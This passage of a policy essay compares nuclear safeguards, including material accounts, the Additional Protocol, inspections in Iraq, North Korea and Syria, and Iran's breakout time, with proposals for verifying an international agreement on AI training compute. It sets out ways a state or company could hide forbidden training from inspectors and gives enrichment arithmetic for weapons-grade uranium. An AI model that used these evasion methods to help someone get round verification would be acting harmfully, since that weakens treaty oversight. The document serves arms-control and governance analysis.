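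Inspectors could detect smaller losses with more frequent balances. In one week the plant would handle about 154 kg of plutonium, and a 1 per cent error on that is about 1.5 kg. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect would then be about 5 kg, less than one significant quantity. Miller reached the same conclusion about weekly balances. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so inspectors would have to measure the material while it was moving through the pipes, and those measurements are less certain.

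Weekly balances are also much worse at detecting slow theft. Eight kilograms stolen over a year is about 150 g a week, a tenth of the weekly error. If the errors varied randomly from week to week, they would partly cancel, and the error on the yearly total would fall to about 11 kg. If they came from one instrument that always read slightly high, they would add up to 80 kg again.

Seals and cameras cover some of the gap. Several reprocessing plants put seals on their tanks of dissolved plutonium and cameras on the route spent fuel takes to the machine that chops it up. Seals and cameras can't monitor large parts of a plant because of the many pipes, pumps and valves in between, so Kuperman and colleagues regard them as a complement to better accounts, not a replacement.

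### Missing plutonium in Japan and Britain

A gap of this size built up at a Japanese fuel plant in Tokai that started up in 1988. Plutonium powder stuck to the insides of the sealed cabinets where staff handled it, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. Instruments could measure the stuck powder only to within about 15 per cent, so inspectors could not exclude a loss of 8 kg even if all the missing plutonium was in the cabinets. The IAEA asked the operator to cut the cabinets open, but the operator refused until a Washington campaign group revealed the discrepancy in 1994. The operator then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and in November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg.

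The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a larger gap. In 2003 Japan admitted that the plutonium measured there since 1977 was 206 kg less than the amount estimated to be in the incoming fuel. Officials later attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the fuel's metal casing, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely.

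At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. Euratom, the European inspectorate responsible for safeguards there, aimed to detect the loss of 8 kg within a month, but nobody noticed this leak for eight months. The plant's accounting staff spotted it before the safety instruments, several of which were faulty. The operator said afterwards that it had designed its accounts to give overall balances, not to track material in near real time.

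None of these cases turned out to involve theft, as far as anyone knows. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest version of IAEA safeguards. The earlier version did fail, but the failures involved secret sites that inspectors never saw. This record is decent evidence that governments have preferred other routes to a bomb, perhaps partly because the accounts deter them. It is weaker evidence that the accounts would catch a careful thief, since a theft small enough to hide within the measurement error would not appear among the known failures.

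### A balance for a data centre

Nuclear accountancy has a direct counterpart in proposals for AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call it compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors confirm the entries. The operator then has to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run. In the form of the nuclear equation:

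unexplained computation = capacity − declared workloads − idle time

A declared data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second, could do about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day at top speed. Real workloads are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 50 per cent of top speed, the centre would do about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP a day. It could then train a model to the AI draft's 10^24 limit in less than two and a half days, and complete the hospital group's exempt run of 3 × 10^24 FLOP in about a week.

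If inspectors can confirm 99 per cent of this computation, the unexplained 1 per cent is equivalent to 100 chips working day and night, or about 4.3 × 10^21 FLOP a day. The table shows how long this 1 per cent would take to reach each limit in the draft, with a site ten times larger for comparison.

| Limit in the AI draft | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, above which a run needs approval | 2.3 days | 6 hours |
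| 10^23 FLOP, the limit on further training of a finished model | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10^24 FLOP, the limit on new models | 234 days | 23 days |

Over a year, the smaller site's unexplained 1 per cent comes to about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the significant quantity is 10^24 FLOP, that is about 1.6 significant quantities, compared with ten for a 1 per cent error at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant. By this measure, a mid-sized data centre would be easier to audit than Rokkasho, but the site with 100,000 chips would be harder. The limit on retraining finished models would be difficult to enforce at either data centre.

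The same statistics apply to computing power. If the accounts had a standard deviation of 1 per cent and inspectors accepted a 5 per cent false alarm rate, a weekly balance would have only about a 26 per cent chance of detecting a steady leak of 1 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent at the same false alarm rate would require accounts accurate to about 0.3 per cent, equivalent to the work of 30 chips in 10,000. Inspectors could instead reach 95 per cent by lowering the alarm level, but they would then get false alarms in about three weeks out of four. Even at a 5 per cent rate, weekly balances at 200 data centres would produce about 520 false alarms a year, each of which American and Chinese officials would have to resolve together.

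One per cent is only an illustration, because no inspectorate has ever kept such accounts, and the real error could easily be larger. An operator might declare that its training software runs at 50 per cent of the chips' top speed when engineers have improved it to 55 per cent. Every declared job would be genuine, but the jobs would finish early, and the chips could do about a tenth more computation than the register implied. That extra computation would reach 10^24 FLOP in 23 days. It could pass as ordinary accounting error, just as stolen plutonium could pass as ordinary MUF.

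### Conserved matter and vanishing chip time

Plutonium lasts, so inspectors can still look for missing material even when they have measured it badly. At Tokai, workers recovered most of the missing powder by taking the equipment apart. If nobody records an hour of chip time in March, there is nothing left to look for in June. A data centre has no opening or closing stock of computing time, so a careful count at the end of the year cannot correct careless records, and inspectors would need reliable ones from the first day.

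Computing power may be more like an enrichment plant's capacity than like nuclear material, because neither can be saved for later if it goes unused. Lyman worries that the owner of a large plant might use a small fraction of its capacity to make highly enriched uranium. If the owner fed in undeclared uranium, the accounts of declared material could still balance. The IAEA calls this misuse, and its glossary gives the example of a reactor operator who makes plutonium by irradiating undeclared uranium. Inspectors therefore check a plant's design and essential equipment as well as its stocks. In a data centre, they might similarly check how the chips are connected and what passes in and out of the building.

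A government cannot save up a year of idle chip time and use it in a week, as it could with plutonium, but it can store a half-trained model. Engineers could train a model on 100 spare chips at each of five data centres, pooling the results by network, and reach 10^24 FLOP in 47 days while each site's accounts were off by only 1 per cent. Cochran objected to a similar weakness in nuclear safeguards, where the goal of detecting one significant quantity applies to each material balance area rather than the whole country. A state could take 7 kg from each of several areas, and inspectors could miss all of it while still meeting the goal in every area. Inspectors of AI would have to add up the unexplained computation across every site in a country, and perhaps across allied countries.

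Copying is a more serious difference. When someone steals plutonium, less remains and the accounts may show the loss, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so the accounts would show nothing missing. Accounts could therefore track the computation that goes into a model, but not the finished model. Governments also could not declare an opening stock of the strong models that are already public, because nobody knows who holds copies. The IAEA ends safeguards on nuclear material once it has been consumed, diluted beyond use or made practically irrecoverable, but no inspector could confirm that the last copy of a model was gone. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a monitored data centre, which would help with new models.

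Timely detection is also harder for computing power than for nuclear material. After stealing plutonium, a government still has to make a bomb from it, and the detection goals depend on that delay. Unrecorded chip time produces the trained model directly. If inspectors discovered a forbidden run the day after it ended, the developer would already have the model and could have copied it many times. Inspectors would therefore have to detect unexplained chip time while the total was still small. Weekly balances, if accurate enough, would give them three chances to catch a 1 per cent leak before it reached 10^23 FLOP.

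The significant quantity of computing power would also keep falling. Better design has reduced the plutonium needed for a bomb too, but over several decades. According to Cochran, modern American weapons use about 3 kg in the part that sets off the main explosion, roughly half what the Nagasaki bomb contained. At the AI draft's assumed rate of progress, the FLOP needed for a given ability would halve in under eight months. The leak that takes 234 days to produce a model of a given ability would take about 78 days a year later and 26 days the year after that. The agency could lower the thresholds to keep up, but the accounts would have to become more accurate at the same rate. The accounting therefore also depends on the draft's restrictions on algorithm research.

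### Power readings

Advocates of compute accounting have several ways to reduce the error. The simplest is to measure electricity, because a busy chip uses much more than an idle one. If an operator declared 2,000 chips idle while using them to train a model, their electricity use would be too high to match the declaration. A meter would show this without revealing trade secrets.

A leak of 1 per cent is harder to detect. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw up to 7 megawatts and 100 draw up to 70 kilowatts. The power used for cooling could easily vary by more than 70 kilowatts between a cool night and a warm afternoon. Separate meters on each rack of chips would remove this problem, but they would not distinguish a permitted workload from a forbidden one that drew similar power. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify workloads from power readings if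 a well-resourced government were trying to deceive the inspectors. It might become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, because they could then learn the pattern of power use for each kind of declared workload.

### Re-running declared workloads

A stronger check is to repeat part of the work. During training, developers already save copies of the weights at intervals so that they can recover from a crash. An inspector could use these copies as follows:

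1. The operator records the code, the training data in the order the chips used them, and the saved weights.
2. The inspector picks a random stretch between two saved copies.
3. A separate data centre starts from the first copy and repeats the training steps.
4. The inspector compares the result with the second copy and notes how much chip time the work took.

A match is good evidence that the operator did the declared work. The time taken helps with the efficiency problem, because if the operator declared a run at 50 per cent of top speed and the software could do better, the run would finish sooner than expected. A match would also link a model's training data to its weights, so a developer could not train on chatbot conversations and hand over X-rays as the training data.

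Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the registered work. If 1 per cent of the stretches in the register were false, 300 random checks would give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. With one-hour stretches, those checks would repeat about 3.4 per cent of a year's work, so a checking centre with around 340 chips could handle the 10,000-chip site. Shorter stretches would take less computing to check but require the operator to save the weights more often.

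Random checks are much less effective if the cheating is spread evenly. If an operator overstated the length of every stretch by 1 per cent, inspectors would find no false stretches, only small timing differences that a slower network or a warmer building could also cause. The results also rarely match exactly. Chips round off numbers, and the rounding can depend on the order in which thousands of chips finish their sums, so two honest runs can end with slightly different weights. Inspectors would have to accept small differences, and a cheat could try to hide within that margin.

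The checking centre may be the hardest part to arrange. It would receive code and data that companies guard closely, so every party would have to trust it not to leak them. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". They also think most of the verification methods they survey need years of research before anyone could use them. In the meantime, they suggest, giving inspectors physical access could often substitute for the missing technology.

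Re-running works better for checking training than for checking everyday use. A chatbot answers millions of requests a day, often containing private information, and the operator would have to store enough of them for inspectors to repeat a sample. At a data centre that mostly serves customers, most of the unexplained computation would probably come from everyday use.

### Counting chips

Chips are easier to account for than what they compute. A chip can carry a serial number and cannot be copied like a file. Like a reactor's fuel assemblies, chips can be counted one by one, so normally none should be missing. A data centre that began the year with 10,000 chips, received 400 and destroyed 150 broken ones under supervision should have 10,250. If inspectors count 10,230, then 20 chips are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the difference.

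An H100 running at half its top speed does about 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP a year, so 64 of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. The AI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside declared facilities would be a natural choice for the significant quantity, and a count could easily detect the loss of 16 chips. A government might replace missing chips with dummies, as it might with fuel assemblies. But if inspectors tested 1,700 of the 10,000 chips at random, they would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 16 dummies. The accounts at a reprocessing plant are far less precise than this.

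In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools for use with AI. As a counterpart to the inventory lists that nuclear operators submit, she proposes a confidential report on a data centre's chips, processors, memory, networking and cooling equipment. She rates this as less feasible in the short term than a public database of AI news or voluntary reports by companies, because it needs an agency with the power to demand the reports. This obstacle is political, and the draft agreement would create such an agency. Baker's rough estimate is that inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost no more than governments already accept for nuclear inspections, provided that the rules cover only large-scale AI work.

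Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because few companies make the chips and partly because developers are getting better at splitting one training run between distant sites. Inspectors would count existing chips, record new ones as they left the factory, and use cameras to check that none left a declared building unannounced. They would also have to witness the destruction of broken chips. Otherwise an operator could report working chips as scrap and move them elsewhere, much as a nuclear plant could overstate the plutonium in its waste.

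Even a complete count of chips would not show what they were being used for. At most reactors, inspectors can learn most of what they need by counting fuel assemblies, because intact fuel in its declared place is not being made into a bomb. But a chip in its declared place could run the hospital group's diagnostic model in the morning and train a general-purpose model in the afternoon. A workable check would probably combine a full count of the group's chips with continuous records of their work and re-runs of random stretches of training. Inspectors could then be fairly confident that the group had used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP on the approved code and data, and that its remaining capacity was too small for a second large run. They would still have to test the finished model to find out how general its abilities were.

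## Looking for what was not declared

A state's declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Inspectors who balance a plant's accounts or re-run a developer's recorded training are checking only whether the declaration is correct. A government could declare ten data centres, account for every chip-hour in them and still run an eleventh that inspectors don't know about.

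### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and accepted inspections. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the fuel at its research reactors, and found it all accounted for. The standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, normally confined them to agreed points in the buildings Iraq had declared, although Tuwaitha had many other buildings.

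After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council let inspectors go anywhere in Iraq. Helped by a defector and American intelligence, they found a secret enrichment programme that had cost billions of dollars, part of it at Tuwaitha itself. Its main method separated uranium isotopes with giant electromagnets. The United States had abandoned that method after the Second World War as too inefficient, so few analysts abroad were looking for it. In June 1991 inspectors near Fallujah photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. Iraq had also irradiated undeclared uranium in one of the inspected reactors and extracted a few grams of plutonium.

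The declared fuel was where Iraq said it was, but the legal work at Tuwaitha gave the secret programme trained staff, laboratories and an ordinary reason for scientists to be there.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA could make some improvements under its existing powers, but others needed new legal authority. In May 1997 its board approved a model agreement for this, the Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), which states adopt alongside their standard agreement. Its main aim, according to the IAEA, is to provide assurance about possible undeclared activities as well as declared ones. A state with a protocol must also declare:

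- research on making or reprocessing nuclear fuel, even if it uses no nuclear material
- uranium mines and the mills that process the ore
- factories that make key equipment, such as the spinning tubes of enrichment centrifuges
- exports of listed equipment, reported every three months
- every building on a nuclear site and its use
- government plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years

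Engineers, machine parts and ore matter because a secret enrichment plant needs them before it produces any material that inspectors could weigh. Inspectors can also compare one state's declaration with another's. If Germany reports selling centrifuge parts to a country that has declared no centrifuge work, the IAEA can ask where the parts went.

The protocol's definition of research leaves out basic science and medical uses of radioactive material. This exclusion does little harm, because a better way to image a tumour with a radioactive tracer does not help anyone enrich uranium. An AI agency could not safely copy it, because a medical AI team might discover a training method that improves language models in general.

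Inspectors also gained access to more places. They can ask to enter any building on a declared nuclear site to confirm that no undeclared work is happening there, without needing any prior suspicion. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* gives the notice periods as at least 24 hours for places outside declared sites, and at least two hours for places on a declared site when inspectors are already there for other reasons. States may limit what inspectors see in order to protect secrets.

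The IAEA uses this access more than a hundred times in a typical year. Because the visits are routine, requesting one does not imply an accusation. The duty to declare more has also revealed undeclared work on its own. In 2004, its first year under the protocol, South Korea disclosed that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium with lasers four years earlier. They had made only about a fifth of a gram, though some of it was enriched to 77 per cent. The government said it had not known. Much like that institute, an exempt AI company would have lawful staff and equipment that a few people could use for undeclared work.

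### Swipe samples and satellite pictures

Enrichment and reprocessing plants shed microscopic dust, which even careful cleaning rarely removes completely. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth about ten centimetres square and seals it in a bag. Laboratories search the cloth for uranium particles and measure the isotopes in each one. A particle a thousandth of a millimetre across, weighing around five trillionths of a gram, is large enough to measure.

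If a plant that declares 4 per cent enrichment once made a little 90 per cent uranium, the average over all the dust might still be near 4 per cent. Measuring the particles one at a time is important because a single particle at 90 per cent would stand out.

The protocol extended such sampling to undeclared sites, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Traces can also remain after a site is cleared. In 2007 Israel bombed a building in eastern Syria, and Syria cleared the rubble and put up a new one. Inspectors who arrived nine months after the bombing still found particles of processed uranium, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the original building had very likely been an undeclared reactor. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA asks Iran about undeclared material at sites it ties to a programme that ran until the early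 2000s.

A particle doesn't prove where the enrichment took place, because dust can travel on clothes or second-hand equipment. Analysts therefore combine samples with commercial satellite images, trade records and scientific papers. Inspectors would have reason to visit an institute that published a paper on laser enrichment but had declared no such work, or a group that suddenly stopped publishing on the subject.

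### North Korea in 1992 and 1993

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged fuel rods once, in 1990. Inspectors took swipe samples from the equipment and could use them to date the work.

Plutonium-241, an isotope in reactor plutonium, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes any americium already formed, so the amount that has built up since shows when the plutonium was separated. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 has turned into americium after one year, and about 14 per cent after three. The samples contained plutonium of several ages, which suggested that North Korea had separated it in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The isotopes in the plutonium also did not match those in the waste that was supposed to have come from it.

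American satellite photographs showed two places near the plant that looked like undeclared waste stores. The waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really made. In February 1993 the IAEA's head, Hans Blix, used an existing power to request a special inspection, which lets the agency go beyond declared sites if it cannot otherwise do its job. North Korea refused, calling the places military sites, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA referred the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty.

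North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its reactor but postponed the visits to the waste stores, which never took place. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The last IAEA inspectors left in 2009, and the agency's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return among its priorities.

Inspectors caught a false declaration within months by analysing dust, but they could not force the government to let them in. The only special inspection the IAEA had carried out before then was in Romania in 1992, at the new government's invitation.

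### The broader conclusion

When the IAEA finds no diversion of declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities in a state with a protocol, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in that state remained in peaceful use. Each conclusion covers one year.

The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with a protocol in force in mid-2025. These include the five recognised nuclear powers and India. The other 138 have comprehensive agreements, which cover all of a state's nuclear material. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report, breaks down the agency's findings for 2025. The table does not include Iran, which is reported separately.

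| Finding for 2025, in states with comprehensive agreements | States |
|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use; search for undeclared work unfinished | 63 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use; no Additional Protocol | 32 |
| No finding, because the state has an outdated agreement for small quantities | 11 |

The EU (2026) adds that Guinea and Somalia brought protocols into force this year. However, the number of states with the broader conclusion stayed at 75, the same as the IAEA's count for 2024.

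States can also lose the conclusion. The IAEA could not draw it for Ukraine because the war prevents inspectors from verifying some declared material there, although they found no indication of anything worrying. Getting the conclusion can also take a long time. The United Arab Emirates has had a protocol since 2010 and has now received the conclusion for a fourth year, according to Rasheed's *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* A state that has the conclusion gets fewer routine inspections. For example, inspectors can check spent fuel less often if they are confident that the country has no hidden plant to extract plutonium from the fuel.

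The conclusion rests on finding nothing, so its strength depends on how likely inspectors would be to find a secret programme if one existed. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a state has one. If inspectors would detect it 80 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If they would detect it only 10 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 4.5 per cent. The IAEA can draw useful conclusions about the absence of enrichment plants because such plants emit particles and need unusual parts. A similar conclusion about AI research would currently be much weaker.

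### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on members accusing one another to reach undeclared sites. A member with doubts about another can ask for an explanation directly or through the OPCW's Executive Council. If its doubts remain after 60 days, Article IX lets it request a special session of all members. It can also skip these steps and demand a challenge inspection.

The OPCW must pass the request to the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. According to IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, the Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision. Otherwise the inspection goes ahead, so no single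 member can veto it.

The clock then runs from the team's arrival in the country:

| Deadline | Duty of the inspected state |
|---|---|
| 12 hours | Start recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| 36 hours | Bring the team to the edge of the site |
| 108 hours | Let the team inside |

An inspection may last up to 84 hours, but a government can first keep inspectors outside for five days, counting the 12 hours' notice. It could not dismantle a nerve agent plant and remove every residue in that time, and the team could search departing vehicles. But five days is enough to shred documents or wipe a disk.

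No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has requested a challenge inspection in nearly thirty years. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) makes the same point while proposing a similar power for AI. People who work on the treaty have suggested that members may fear the accused state will retaliate with a request of its own. They may also worry that a search that finds nothing would clear a guilty state and embarrass the accuser, who might also have revealed an intelligence source. Members may have had other ways to get answers. A more favorable explanation is that the power may deter cheating simply by existing.

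### Testing the explanations on Syria

Syria's declarations were incomplete from the start. OPCW staff have pursued open questions and undeclared cylinders, and samples from a military research site in 2014 and 2015 also contained traces of nerve agent precursors that Syria had not declared there. Several governments publicly accused Syria of cheating. Syria was the obvious place to use a challenge inspection, if members were ever going to use one.

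The threat of a challenge inspection clearly did not deter Syria, which had been open to one from the day it joined the treaty and hid weapons anyway. Fear of retaliation does little to explain why no government requested one. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites in April 2018, so they were presumably not afraid that Syria would respond by asking to inspect an American factory. Russia might have asked on Syria's behalf, but that seems a minor worry by comparison.

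The existence of alternatives explains much better why no member formally challenged Syria. In September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council agreed that inspectors should visit any site that a member linked to Syria's programme, unless the Director-General thought a visit unwarranted. A special team of OPCW staff questioned Syrian officials about their declaration, and another investigated reported attacks. A formal challenge would have added legal weight but little access.

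Members also had reason to fear that a challenge inspection would find nothing. OPCW inspectors visited the Barzah research centre in Damascus twice in 2017 and found no evidence of banned work. The United States, Britain and France destroyed it in April 2018, saying it was a centre of Syria's chemical weapons programme. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead of bombing. The legal argument has merit, but another clean report from Barzah would have helped the Syrian government whether or not it was cheating.

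Danger on the ground made every option harder. The OPCW's team, delayed by gunfire, reached the site in Douma two weeks after the attack there that month.

Syria was at war and had special inspection arrangements, so its case does not explain why nobody has challenged Russia or Iran. The risk of retaliation may matter more in those cases. In October 2021, 45 members used the convention's milder procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of Alexei Navalny, and Russia responded with questions for several of those countries. An AI agreement in which only the United States and China could realistically challenge each other would face the same risk, which is one reason to prefer visits that start automatically.

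### What a search for hidden AI work would be looking for

The AI agreement's drafters expect large undeclared data centres to be fairly easy to find and small ones much harder. Scher considers secret sites the hardest problem in verifying research restrictions.

Research into better algorithms can need very few chips. Scher cites an analysis by Peter Barnett, which found that about half the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight chips is half the number a state would have to declare under the AI draft, and 10^21 FLOP is a tenth of the computation a developer would have to report. At half speed, eight H100s would do that much computation in about three days. They draw less than 6 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no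 method that could reliably find all such clusters.

An exempt company would not need to hide the chips. Eight chips in a declared data centre of 10,000 are 0.08 per cent of its capacity, far too little to show up in the accounts. The staff would already know how to train models and would have a legitimate reason to be in the building. The hospital group's engineers could test a new general-purpose method one weekend and record it as a failed experiment on X-rays.

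Barnett's figure covers only successful ideas and leaves out the many that failed. The other half of the innovations needed more than eight chips even to develop. Developers also report that ideas which work in small experiments often disappoint in large ones, and Scher points to research showing that some of the most important innovations only pay off at scale. A hidden team would therefore need more chips to find out which of its discoveries mattered. A government that wanted steady progress would probably become more visible over time, but a small hidden team could still find one good idea.

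The limited number of researchers is a more encouraging constraint. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of researchers worldwide matter for the most advanced AI. He guesses that making the work a crime would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, a figure he calls speculative. With a pool of 30,000, that would leave the equivalent of 300 to 3,000 people working. Many of them might work for governments, which a criminal law would not deter.

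### Ways to find it

Scher lists 28 verification mechanisms, many borrowed from other fields. He expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against covert projects. The record in other treaties supports him. A defector helped inspectors in Iraq, and another, the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik, told Britain about the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1989. But that programme had been running since the early 1970s, with thousands of employees. Programmes that were never discovered can't be counted, so the record doesn't show how often these methods fail.

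Informants are much more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. If each person on a project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 95 per cent with 300 people and about 10 per cent with ten. Scher suggests raising the odds by offering informants rewards, and asylum for them and their families. He cites the American financial regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

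Inspectors could also interview researchers, as the chemical convention allows at inspected plants. An official from the researcher's own country might sit in to prevent abuse by foreign inspectors, but this would also discourage a Chinese or American engineer from revealing a state secret. Scher proposes international search warrants, approved by a judge whom the host country had accepted, but these would also depend on its government's cooperation. He includes lie detectors among his methods and acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability.

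At declared organisations the agency would have more to work with, and this is where most exempt companies would fall if their work resembled restricted research. Scher proposes several layers:

- Researchers register their plans in advance, and the agency reviews them before work starts.
- Software checks all the organisation's code for restricted methods and reports only what is relevant.
- Full-time auditors work on site, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978.
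- At least five employees from different divisions sign regular statements that no restricted research is under way.
- The agency reviews results before publication.

Plan review mainly prevents accidents. A company that wanted to cheat would submit an innocent plan, although it would then have no excuse if inspectors found something else in its code. The signed statements take little effort but, as Scher concedes, would not stop a capable adversary. Code review is probably the most useful measure for exempt firms, because it examines the work itself. Inspectors would need some assurance that the firm has handed over all its code and that nobody has tricked the reviewing software.

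People may also become a weaker source of evidence. If AI systems can do the research, a secret project needs chips and a copy of a capable model but few employees who might talk. Scher would therefore also restrict models that can do AI research. For example, he suggests limiting code to 5 per cent of a model's training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. A medical model could probably still be useful within these limits, but an exempt coding model could not.

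### What a finished training run leaves behind

Swipe samples can reveal nuclear work years later, even if the owner has demolished the building. But eight chips used for a forbidden AI experiment look no different a month afterwards. An inspector might find logs, saved weights, a rental bill or notes, and researchers tend to keep records because their work is difficult. However, a careful team can delete its files more easily than Syria could clean a bombed reactor site, and the inspector could not use isotopes to date the work.

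The most lasting trace of undeclared research may be the method it produces. A new training method brings no benefit until somebody uses it, and the largest data centres are the most likely to be inspected. Scher suggests reviewing the code of every monitored run for methods that are relevant to the most advanced AI and were not known before the agreement. If the hospital group's next model trained three times as efficiently as anyone expected, the agency could ask where the improvement came from, much as the IAEA asked North Korea about its plutonium. Tests might also reveal an unexplained jump in ability, though Scher would treat that only as a reason to investigate.

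A government could avoid the review by using its discovery only on hidden chips, where it would have much less computing power. An exempt company could discover a general method in secret, register a plan to develop it for protein models, and then pretend to discover it in front of the inspectors. If the agency approved the method for wider use, the company could claim to have developed it lawfully. The agency could remove most of the benefit by approving the method only for protein data.

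## How fast a permitted facility could be turned to prohibited work

A government can also cheat without hiding anything in advance. It can declare a permitted facility, let inspectors correctly confirm for years that the work there is peaceful, then expel them and start prohibited work. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice, the route North Korea took.

Breakout time is how long a state needs to get from its permitted holdings to a prohibited result once it decides to do so. For uranium, analysts usually mean the time to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, excluding the time to build the bomb.

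### The work already done in reactor fuel

An enrichment plant splits uranium gas into a stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and one slightly poorer, then repeats the process many times. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU):

SWU = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, W and F are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. If the feed is natural uranium and the waste contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235, producing one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes 218 kg of feed and about 193 SWU. One significant quantity (25 kg of uranium-235) is contained in 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, which takes about 5,360 SWU to produce.

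The table shows how much of that work a state has already done if it starts from enriched uranium. It assumes that no material is lost and that the plant returns waste from later steps, at the natural level of 0.711 per cent, to the start of the process. The last column is for a plant with a capacity of 100,000 SWU a year, roughly what one large power reactor needs.

| Starting material | Amount needed for one significant quantity | Share of the work already done | SWU remaining | Time at a plant that fuels one reactor |
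|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | 0% | 5,360 | 20 days |
| 3.67% | 838 kg | 73% | 1,457 | 5 days |
| 20% | 129 kg | 92% | 433 | 38 hours |
| 60% | 42 kg | 98% | 114 | 10 hours |

Making fuel for a power station already involves most of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Enrichment mainly removes uranium-238, and nearly all of that happens early. To make each kilogram of bomb-grade uranium, a plant has to process 218 kg of natural uranium, but only 30 kg of uranium already enriched to 3.67 per cent, or 1.5 kg at 60 per cent.

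These times are too short for a real plant, because engineers would have to reconnect the centrifuges for higher enrichment. The IAEA estimates that the state would then need one to three weeks to turn the gas into metal parts. But a government could save time by wasting uranium. If it left 20 per cent uranium-235 in the waste when enriching from 60 to 90 per cent, it would need 49 kg of the 60 per cent uranium instead of 42 kg, though only about 62 SWU.

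### The limits in the 2015 Iran deal

Iran signed a nuclear deal with six powers, including the United States, in July 2015. It agreed to three limits, each lasting ten or fifteen years:

- enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent
- a stock of no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, which contains about 203 kg of uranium
- no more than 5,060 operating centrifuges, all of the oldest type, the IR-1

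The American government said this would lengthen the breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The table's method gives similar results. Before the deal, Iran had about 10,000 centrifuges running and tonnes of low-enriched uranium. If an IR-1 does 0.9 SWU a year, those centrifuges would have needed about 59 days to do the remaining 1,457 SWU.

The stock permitted under the deal represented only 944 SWU of enrichment work. Iran would have had to do the remaining 4,415 SWU with centrifuges capable of about 4,550 a year, which takes just under twelve months. The negotiators needed both limits to get a year. Iran would have taken four months with the centrifuge limit alone and plenty of low-enriched uranium, or six months with the stock limit alone and 10,000 centrifuges.

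Inspectors still checked that the uranium was in peaceful use, and the deal gave them more access than before. The limits were meant to give other governments time to act if Iran stopped cooperating.

### From withdrawal to war

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019. It was enriching uranium to 20 per cent by January 2021 and to 60 per cent by April, saying it needed the material for medical isotopes.

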